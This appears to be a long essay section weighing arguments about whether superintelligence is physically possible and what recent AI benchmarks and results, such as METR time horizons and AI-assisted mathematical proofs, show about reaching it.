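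This reasoning has two steps. The first is that machines could match human minds because human minds exist, and the second is that machines able to match them could also be made to far exceed them. Most arguments for impossibility are against the first step, although the second has less evidence behind it.

### From brains to machines

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski calls superintelligence an idea that "eats smart people", but he clearly states the case that it is possible in his talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). To attack the fear that a machine will suddenly outgrow us, he lists six premises behind it. The first two are that thinking minds exist and that the brain is an ordinary, though extraordinarily complicated, arrangement of matter, which we could in principle copy in electronics. The third is that many kinds of mind are possible and no physical law caps intelligence at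 the human level. The fourth is that computers can still become much smaller and faster before reaching the limits of physics. The last two, that an electronic mind would work at electronic speed and would keep redesigning itself, mostly concern how suddenly superintelligence would arrive.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the same thought into two explicit arguments. One is about emulating a brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. It runs as follows:

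1. The human brain is a machine, a system of parts that follow laws and interact in lawful ways.
2. We will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense. The third premise follows if intelligence is judged by behaviour. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, deny that an emulation would really understand anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside because a system with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had an inner life. The same applies to a race, since a weapon designed by such a system would work equally well whether or not the system was conscious.

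That leaves the second premise, which Chalmers expects to come true within centuries unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Physical possibility requires only that some artificial arrangement of matter could do the brain's work, even if nobody ever builds it.

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. He allows that evolution may have needed a history too complex to repeat, or enormous luck. The worry about luck is reasonable, because we would find that intelligence had evolved on our planet whether that happens on every suitable planet or on one in a trillion. But the amount of luck needed affects how long a search for intelligence might take, not whether such intelligence is possible.

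Chalmers also mentions a more basic objection, that something non-physical helps to control the brain. He is sympathetic to some non-physical accounts of consciousness. He sees little evidence for this claim, but doesn't think the matter is entirely settled. He believed human-level AI was possible, but in 2010 he said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

### Neurons and chips

A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs through billions of cycles. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, and optical fibre carries them at about 200 million. A human brain also has to run on about 20 watts and fit, at birth, in a skull small enough to pass through the birth canal. A large data centre can draw 100 million watts, as much as five million brains.

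The brain's roughly 86 billion neurons all work at once, so these ratios don't make a chip millions of times as capable as a brain. Total computation per second is a fairer comparison. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated this for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than thirty experts. The report counts floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division.

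Carlsmith's most trusted method estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. It gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Another method starts from a part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, whose job machines can already roughly do, and scales up to the whole brain.

A third method uses the brain's energy supply to estimate an upper limit on its operations per second. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts therefore can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations per second than that. Carlsmith does not consider this method conclusive, but thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would take more computing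 power than this limit.

The table expresses each estimate as a number of Nvidia H100s, AI chips from 2022 that each perform about 10^15 low-precision operations per second and draw 700 watts.

| FLOP per second | Carlsmith's assessment | H100 chips | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of the plausible range | One hundredth of a chip | 7 watts |
| 10^15 | More likely than not enough | 1 | 700 watts |
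| 10^17 | Top of the plausible range | 100 | 70 kilowatts |
| 10^21 | Less than 10% likely that more is needed | 1 million | 700 megawatts |

The estimates in the table differ by a factor of 100 million, and neuroscientists have no consensus on which is right. But companies can already buy the hardware described in even the last row, so a shortage of raw computation does not make human-level AI physically impossible. By the middle estimate, a brain uses about a thirty-fifth of the power of a chip that does the same work. But machines can be larger than a brain and use more than its 20 watts.

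Carlsmith stresses that a computer would also need enough memory, fast enough connections and the right software, which may be very hard to create. In machine learning, creating software takes far more computation than running it. ResNet-152, a program that recognises images, used about 10^10 operations to classify one picture, while training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many.

### Gödel's theorem

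The oldest impossibility argument comes from logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For each such system, one can construct a sentence that amounts to "This sentence is unprovable in the system". If the system proved the sentence, it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore can't prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

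In 1961, the philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his claim that a machine is by its nature "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". If so, he argued, then for every consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a sentence that we can see is true but the machine can't produce as true. The physicist Roger Penrose later put the point in the first person: if I can perceive a truth beyond a given system, I can't be that system.

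The argument's weak point is consistency, because we can see that the Gödel sentence is true only if we know that the system never contradicts itself. A machine can also prove that *if* it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but it can't prove that it is consistent. People aren't in a better position, since nobody could simply see that a system as complicated as a whole mind was free of contradictions, and people often contradict themselves.

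Lucas also can't assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" without contradicting himself, although everyone else can see that it is true. Nobody infers from this that other people have a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

*Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* gives a different reply, that an artificial intelligence is a subject that uses computers to exist, rather than the computer itself. The reply is brief but has some merit, because a program can guess, make mistakes and revise its conclusions even though the chips running it follow exact rules. Its statements therefore needn't form a consistent system of the kind Gödel's theorem covers.

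Chalmers points out that even if Lucas and Penrose are right, a superintelligence doesn't have to be a conventional computer. Penrose thinks the brain is a physical mechanism that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can reproduce. If so, engineers could try to build devices that use the same processes. And being unable to prove one peculiar sentence about itself would hardly stop a machine from surpassing us at medicine or engineering.

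### Minds too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, have argued since 2019 that AGI is impossible. Saba (2022), reviewing their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called their argument perhaps the strongest anyone has made against the possibility of AGI. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so their argument doesn't rely on souls or unknown physics.

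Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, start from the fact that computers run algorithms and algorithms implement mathematical models. Explicit equations capture how some systems behave. Others, which Landgrebe and Smith call complex systems, evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings, change with context and have no fixed set of possible states. They class the human organism as a complex system, and hold that mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. More computing power can't help if nobody has an adequate model to run.

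The formal core of their case is that complex systems are non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. These average 1.05, so the group's expected gain is 5% per round. But a typical gambler has about as many bad rounds as good ones, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% per round. If everyone starts with $100, the typical gambler has about 52 cents after a hundred rounds, while the expected average is about $13,000 because a few people become extremely rich.

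A machine learning program adjusts itself until it makes few errors on its training examples. The theory guarantees few errors on later examples only if they come from the same source as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing the source, so the guarantee never applies.

They also answer the argument from emulation. This argument assumes that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, which they write is a conjecture, not a theorem. Even if it is true, simulating a brain would require the right equations and starting state for about 10^26 interacting particles and everything around them. A perfect simulation of one brain would still reproduce only one course of events, without predicting how an open environment will develop.

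Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objected that Landgrebe and Smith's book had shown only a practical impossibility with current mathematics. He argued that they had not ruled out other kinds of theory, and that a useful machine might not need a perfect theory. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. That would be a very great obstacle, but not a law of nature. Landgrebe and Smith say they don't consider a complex system uncomputable once its workings are known. The dispute is therefore mostly about what people can find out, which belongs to the third of the four grades, reachability by known methods.

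Landgrebe and Smith also require too much of a machine. Two doctors' brains differ in detail, and neither doctor has a model of the other's, but both can diagnose pneumonia. A machine likewise has to do the task, not predict what a particular brain will do next. Its maker doesn't need a complete theory of how it works either, since evolution produced brains without one. Landgrebe and Smith agree that human brains respond well to new situations without preparation, and they call this intelligence. But if one physical system can do this in a world that no mathematics fully describes, the world's unpredictability can't be what prevents another from doing it.

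The missing guarantee is also less serious than it sounds. Most doctors trained on last year's patients cope with next year's, though no theorem guarantees that they will. A machine without such a guarantee may succeed or fail when circumstances change, and the only way to find out is to try it.

Some earlier versions of the argument were easier to test. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI would have to emulate human behaviour in dialogue, and that no program could do so because no mathematical model of that behaviour was possible. Chatbots now hold long conversations on almost any subject, so the argument holds only if "emulate" means something stricter than conversing well. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compared a machine's partial emulation of a mind to a weather forecast's partial emulation of the weather. But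 a forecast is useful even though it doesn't reproduce the weather itself. Likewise, if a partial emulation of a mind can answer questions, write programs and plan, the parts it lacks may not matter to someone who wants that work done.

### A proof about learning from data

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical proof that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the number of steps required grows too quickly to be practical as the situations become more complex. A task that takes n² steps requires 10,000 steps when n = 100. If it takes 2^n steps, it requires about 10^30, which would take a computer performing a billion billion steps per second about 40,000 years.

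Van Rooij and colleagues describe a task they call AI-by-Learning. An imagined engineer, Dr. Ingenia, has to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, whose behaviour is human-like slightly more often than chance would produce. She can collect as many error-free examples of situations and how people behave in them as she has time for, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A program that would solve her problem certainly exists, and her method only needs a non-negligible chance of success.

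Their proof connects it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which starts with strings of 0s and 1s, each labeled 0 or 1. The task is to determine whether a short, fast program can predict every label or no program of that length can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, given a guarantee that one of the two is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this task is NP-hard, which puts it among the problems that most experts believe no fast algorithm can solve.

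Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could give it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and its label as the behaviour. They could run it several times, test the resulting programs on new strings and keep the best. If that program did better than chance, a perfect predictor must exist, and if it didn't, there almost certainly isn't one. The method would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if no fast algorithm can do that, no fast method can solve AI-by-Learning either.

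The result depends on the standard but unproved assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, even ones that make random choices. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from the result that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, and that today's systems are "decoys", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive they seem. They extend these conclusions to single broad capacities such as language and perception.

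Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap between the proof and these conclusions. The data are examples of human behaviour in the informal account, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The labels in Perfect-vs-Chance, for example, could come from a cryptographic scrambling procedure that hides every pattern from a learner. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from *every* such source, but it does not show that human behaviour is a source from which no fast method can learn.

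Human behaviour is full of structure. A record of people's chess moves reflects the rules of chess, and pictures of the world have regularities that random dots lack. A learning method can have a built-in tendency, called an inductive bias, to look for such patterns. The proof, like the "no free lunch" theorems, covers many problems with no usable pattern, though it concerns the hardest cases rather than the average.

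Guerzhoy shows the gap in the proof by replacing human-like AI with the task of classifying photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning this task is intractable too, but a neural network learned it in 2012. By the same reasoning, learning to tell dark pictures from light ones would also be intractable.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people with pen and paper can carry out very complicated procedures, some of which might be impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people usually write down the intermediate steps, which makes the procedures easier to learn, and that code for many of them probably exists already. Leaving out vital information can make anything unlearnable. For instance, nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, but that isn't an interesting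 limit on AI. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that machines *can* learn human-like behaviour efficiently, and nobody has proved that either.

Even a repaired proof would leave superintelligence physically possible. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that human thought may be a form of computation, which a machine could in principle carry out. They deny that anyone can find the right program in a realistic amount of time, so their objection, like most of Landgrebe and Smith's, belongs to the third grade. The theorem is also about machines that resemble humans, and a superintelligence could be very unlike us, just as a chess engine beats every grandmaster without playing like one.

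None of these arguments gives a good reason to think that physics forbids a machine as capable as a person. A sceptic would have to show that the brain depends on something non-physical, or on a physical process that nobody could reproduce in an artificial device. The case that such a machine is possible is about as strong as it can be for something that doesn't yet exist, but it isn't proof, because nobody has built one from a complete understanding of the brain.

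### From matching to exceeding

Human brains show that human-level intelligence is possible, but not that superintelligence is. *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable and will arrive soon*, a forum post by someone who expects AGI but tried to make the best case against it, notes that stars prove fusion is possible and that some species resist cancer or don't age. There is no such natural example of a mind far beyond ours.

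One reader replied that an AI as competent as the most competent person, but a hundred times as fast and instantly copyable, would be powerful enough. The case that superintelligence is possible through speed or numbers is almost as strong as the case that AI can match humans. Nothing known in physics limits thought to the speed of neurons, and anyone with enough hardware can copy software. The hardware required could be a practical barrier, but not a physical one. If one mind needs 10^15 FLOP per second, running it a hundred times as fast takes at least 10^17, or about a hundred H100s. If one mind needs 10^21, the same speedup takes a hundred million chips and 70 gigawatts, roughly the output of seventy large nuclear reactors.

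It is less certain that a mind could be far better than ours in quality. Chalmers admits that brain emulation alone doesn't lead there, because a more accurate copy of a brain isn't a cleverer brain. He expects more from machine learning and artificial evolution, since people who had reached the human level by either method could probably improve the method and go further. He also considers the possibility that we are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that no easy path leads upward from minds like ours. He replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit, and that designers, unlike evolution, can jump to a quite different kind of mind without moving in small steps.

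Ceglowski makes the same point with a cheetah. Someone who saw one before the industrial age might have thought that nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle does. Evolution could produce a motorcycle only indirectly, by first producing people who could build one. The comparison shows that a biological record needn't be a physical limit, but not how much more intelligent than humans a mind could be, because physicists understand the limits on speed far better than anyone understands the limits on intelligence.

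Individual tasks give more direct evidence. People had played Go for more than two thousand years when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. This showed that the best human play had not been close to the limit. In noughts and crosses, any adult can learn to play perfectly, so no superintelligence could do better. Many important tasks may lie between these two games.

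Landgrebe and Smith's argument is more persuasive against superintelligence than against human-level AI. If tiny differences that nobody can measure decide how an economy or a war develops, extra intelligence soon stops improving the forecast. A machine could be far better than us at mathematics, engineering and medicine, and only slightly better at predicting what a rival government will do.

The case for minds that far exceed ours in quality is good but not conclusive. It depends on the judgement that evolution, working with slow cells, little energy and a small skull, is unlikely to have produced minds near the best that matter allows. Ceglowski, who doesn't believe the larger argument about superintelligence, agrees that we have no reason in advance to think human minds are near that limit. He says the smartest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as people, and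 that nobody knows how to find out.

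## What present AI systems show about reaching it

The race rests on the premise that superintelligence is physically possible and that known methods will lead to it soon. Most of the evidence on whether these methods will work, and how soon, comes from the AI systems that companies have already built.

### The case against current methods

Nearly all of those systems are neural networks, programs containing billions of numbers that training adjusts. Newport doubts that making them larger will be enough. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* goes further, arguing that AGI can't emerge from present kinds of network at any size, because their design leaves them incapable of genuine understanding. It draws partly on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. As with an emulated brain,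 though, only the answers matter for a race, whether or not there is understanding behind them. To show a limit on what networks can do, a critic has to name tasks that they will keep failing.

From summer 2024 to spring 2025, 24 researchers on a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) studied the state of AI research. According to The Decoder, they concluded that AI systems struggled to plan over long periods, couldn't learn continuously and lacked the structured memory of past events that people have. They also found gaps in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. The inability to learn continuously may be the most serious weakness. A new employee gets better at the job with experience, but a standard LLM's network doesn't change with use, so it depends on notes to carry anything over.

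The panel also surveyed 475 people, of whom 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies. According to TechSpot, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Van der Weij writes in a forum post that 77% prioritized an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. Most respondents had less money at stake than the executives who predict AGI, but probably also less access to the companies' newest work. They were also judging only current approaches, so the 76% would include anyone who expected AGI by 2030 but thought it needed one more big idea.

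Tim Dettmers, a professor known for getting large models to run on cheaper hardware, argues from the physics of computing in the December 2025 blog post *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dettmers begins with the resources needed to move numbers from memory to a chip's arithmetic circuits, which rise with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data. Dettmers says that a manufacturer could easily fit 10^19 operations per second on one chip, about ten thousand times the speed of an H100, but that memory couldn't supply the numbers fast enough to make the speed useful.

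Dettmers also argues that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Suppose each equal step in quality takes ten times as much computation as the one before. Every step costs the same if computation becomes ten times cheaper between steps, but the third costs a hundred times as much as the first if the price of computation stays the same. Dettmers thinks chips stopped offering much better value around 2018 and that later gains came from tricks that work only once or twice. One was to store numbers in fewer bits, going from 16 to 8 and then to 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so there is little left to cut. Dettmers expects improvements in how chips are linked together to run out in 2026 or 2027, and thinks scaling has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

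This is a good reason to doubt that recent growth can continue for decades. But the argument is about cost, and it doesn't show at what level of ability further progress becomes too expensive. Superintelligence might need two more tenfold increases in computation or twenty. Dettmers also counts physical work as part of AGI, so success in software or mathematics alone could not refute the post's title.

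### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR gives problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. It also pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the same problems, and measures difficulty by how long they take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

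To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person takes, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance at a four-hour task, an 80% chance at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a 16-hour task.

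The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. Its 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of solving a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at a little over two hours, always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

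In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the horizons using 228 tasks. The first four rows of the table come from that update, and the last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
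| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The longest horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. The last interval in the table is so wide because the best models could do nearly all of the tasks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities.

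In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish still doubles about every 3.6 months. If that rate held, models would go from 40-hour tasks to 2,000-hour tasks, a working year, in about 20 months, in the summer of 2028. At the slower average rate since 2019, they would get there around the end of 2029.

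A one-year time horizon wouldn't amount to superintelligence. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to finish it, so a task that nobody can finish has no length. The measure can show AI catching up with people on longer and longer projects, but not how far it has surpassed them.

The human times are also less certain than they look on the graph. In January, METR had measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for such uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's. A horizon of one working week could then really be about two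 working days or about eleven.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion. Tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may reflect this easy stretch, but the growth from five hours to a working week can't, because it lies well above that range. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that, like IQ scores, measures of AI capability lack equal units, so the exponential growth is in the length of the tasks and not necessarily in ability.

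A larger worry is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions, and a program can score the result. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that in the original data no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. METR says that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. It also compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire, since somebody who already knew the project would be quicker.

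Companies' own records suggest that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use their models internally. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A model with a 40-hour horizon on the benchmark would therefore manage about an hour of real research. These ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR horizons from another index of capability. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) also cites findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

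Such a gap matters more for the race if it is widening. If horizons for real work grew as fast as those on the benchmark, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of five doublings, or only about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A widening gap would make the delay longer, possibly by many years, but four months of data aren't enough to tell how long.

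### Superhuman results and simple mistakes

In mathematics, AI has already done things that no person had managed. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams writes that the proof might be the most important mathematical advance in a century. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

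OpenAI's results covered more problems with less help. On 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the preprints a day after their release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

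The evidence from medicine is also strong, but the human opponents were weaker. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study in which an AI system called MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. A superintelligence would have to beat the best specialists, and the smaller gap on typical cases is consistent with generalists not being the best at diagnosing rare diseases. Patients often see a generalist first, so the result matters in practice even if it doesn't meet the definition of superintelligence.

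Models of the same generation also make mistakes that few people would. Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 of them on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text.

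The team built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so 14% isn't a normal failure rate. But even rare errors add up over a long job. If each of 34 steps has a 98% chance of going right, the whole job has only about a 50% chance, unless someone catches the errors. Models now finish week-long software tasks, so they presumably catch many of their own errors there, where they can run the program and see it fail. It is less clear how they would notice that they had misread a picture.

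### What mathematics shows about general ability

Computers can check proofs and, often, programs, so developers can train models on mathematics and software by reinforcement learning, which has a model try many solutions and strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Checking is just as useful after training, because a hundred bad attempts at a proof waste only computing time. Progress on 9% of a list of open problems is therefore a major achievement in mathematics, but a 9% success rate would be unacceptable in surgery, where failures harm patients.

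The mathematical results therefore have two possible explanations. The models may have a broad ability that shows up first where answers are quick to check. Or training may have made them extremely good at checkable work without improving them much at other work, as happened with chess programs, which became unbeatable at chess but gained no ability in fields such as law.

METR's November update included some tasks that help tell these apart. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. In another task, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In June, METR had already seen Mythos 5 make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first in an open-ended research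 task. Dettmers had a similar experience. In January 2026 he wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, but after he had spent over 100 hours building one to handle email, he found ordinary Gmail faster.

These findings are evidence against the idea that a model skilled in mathematics will be skilled at everything else, but they don't show that the models are as narrow as chess programs. The same models write software, translate and answer medical questions, and METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with time horizons of very different lengths. Designing a test that METR would want to use is also hard for people. Most likely, the models have some general ability, and training on checkable problems has raised their mathematics and programming far above their other skills.

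A convincing demonstration of general ability would use tasks chosen after the model's training ended, in fields its developers hadn't concentrated on. Some tasks would have no checkable answer. Experts would compare the model's work with that of leading practitioners, without knowing which was which. The model would have to do well every time, because a high average can include disastrous failures. At least one task would last for months and require the model to learn an unfamiliar job along the way, which the AAAI panel thought AI couldn't do. A system that beat the best people throughout would be superintelligent, or very close to it.

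Evidence that known methods *lead* to superintelligence could come earlier than that. If scores on judgement-heavy tasks rose steadily from one generation of models to the next without a new kind of design, the third grade of feasibility would look fairly secure. METR's November results could be the first point in such a series, but they can't establish a trend on their own.

Chen and colleagues (2026) argued in *Nature* that AI has already reached human-level intelligence, a year after most of those in the AAAI survey had doubted that scaling would ever produce AGI. Part of the disagreement is about which humans to compare with. Few adults can write software, prove theorems and translate between dozens of languages, but nobody thinks the rest lack general intelligence. If the standard is one competent adult, Chen and colleagues have a reasonable case, though a sceptic can answer that a competent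 adult learns on the job and doesn't keep misreading simple pictures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI more strictly, requiring AI to match the most competent humans in every field, and AGI clearly hasn't arrived by that definition.

If Chen and colleagues are right, known methods have already reached the human level, and it becomes harder to believe that they will stop just above it. But this would also be awkward for supporters of the race, because several companies would have reached human-level AI at roughly the same time and none would have gained a decisive strategic advantage from it.

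### How the predictions have fared

Dettmers suggested in December 2025 that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau, with no meaningful improvements to follow. In the next twelve months, the time horizon rose from about five hours to about a week and AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so he was wrong about software and mathematics. He also expected a superintelligence to fill gaps in what people can do but not to extend the frontier, which is hard to defend now that much weaker systems have done so in mathematics. His two-year deadline for scaling doesn't pass until December 2027, and he could also argue that the recent gains came from better training methods rather than scale.

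The AAAI panel's criticism about long-term planning is now much weaker, at least for software. None of the results above tests whether models can learn continuously, so the panel's criticism on that point still stands. The 76% may also still be right, because scaling hasn't yet produced anything that people agree to call AGI.

Good forecasters without a theory about AI's limits have underestimated it as well. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Williams points out that AI achieved this in July 2025. One miss proves little, because about one in 43 events given that probability will happen even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But people much closer to the field have erred in the same direction. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works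 at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours, but it had reached around 40 hours by November.

Others have expected too much. *AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid progress to superintelligence, and Naam calculates that the task lengths in its original version are more than 110 times those in OpenAI's and Google's internal data. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written an earlier scenario in 2021 of how AI would develop up to 2026, which Williams thinks has held up surprisingly well. Dettmers reports that many friends at leading laboratories once expected software engineering to be fully automated very soon, but that most had changed their minds by January 2026. The record is short, but it suggests that people tend to underestimate how soon AI will pass a well-defined test, while enthusiasts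 overestimate how soon it will do the corresponding job.

Surveys of experts are even less help with dates. The 2047 estimate that Rendall and colleagues cite comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). The respondents answered in 2023, when the best model had a time horizon of about four minutes. In a similar survey one year earlier, the estimate was 2060. The wording of the question changed the date even more. When the researchers asked about machines that could take over every *occupation*, and not just every *task*, the date with a 50% chance was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two answers shouldn't be 69 years apart. A race can't be planned around a date that depends so much on phrasing, but the surveys do show that many experts took the possibility of such machines seriously before most of the recent progress.

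### Speed and direction

Williams separates what believers in imminent superintelligence claim about AI's direction from what they claim about its speed and scale. On direction, they say AI will do more and more of the work of improving AI, overtake people in more and more fields and transform society. On speed and scale, they say all this will happen within a few years and go extremely far.

Williams doubts the claims about speed and scale, partly because they predict the largest and fastest transformation in history, and such predictions rarely come true. But he considers none of the sceptics' arguments decisive, and thinks even the best of them don't undermine the predicted direction of change. At most, they show that AI will improve itself more slowly, that superintelligence will be more uneven and less powerful, and that society will change more gradually than the believers expect.

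Most of the recent evidence fits this view. Naam's figures on real work and METR's judgement tasks give reason to expect slower and more uneven progress, but not a reversal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was already speeding up research there, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Unlike the other sceptics, Dettmers denies that large improvements will continue at all.

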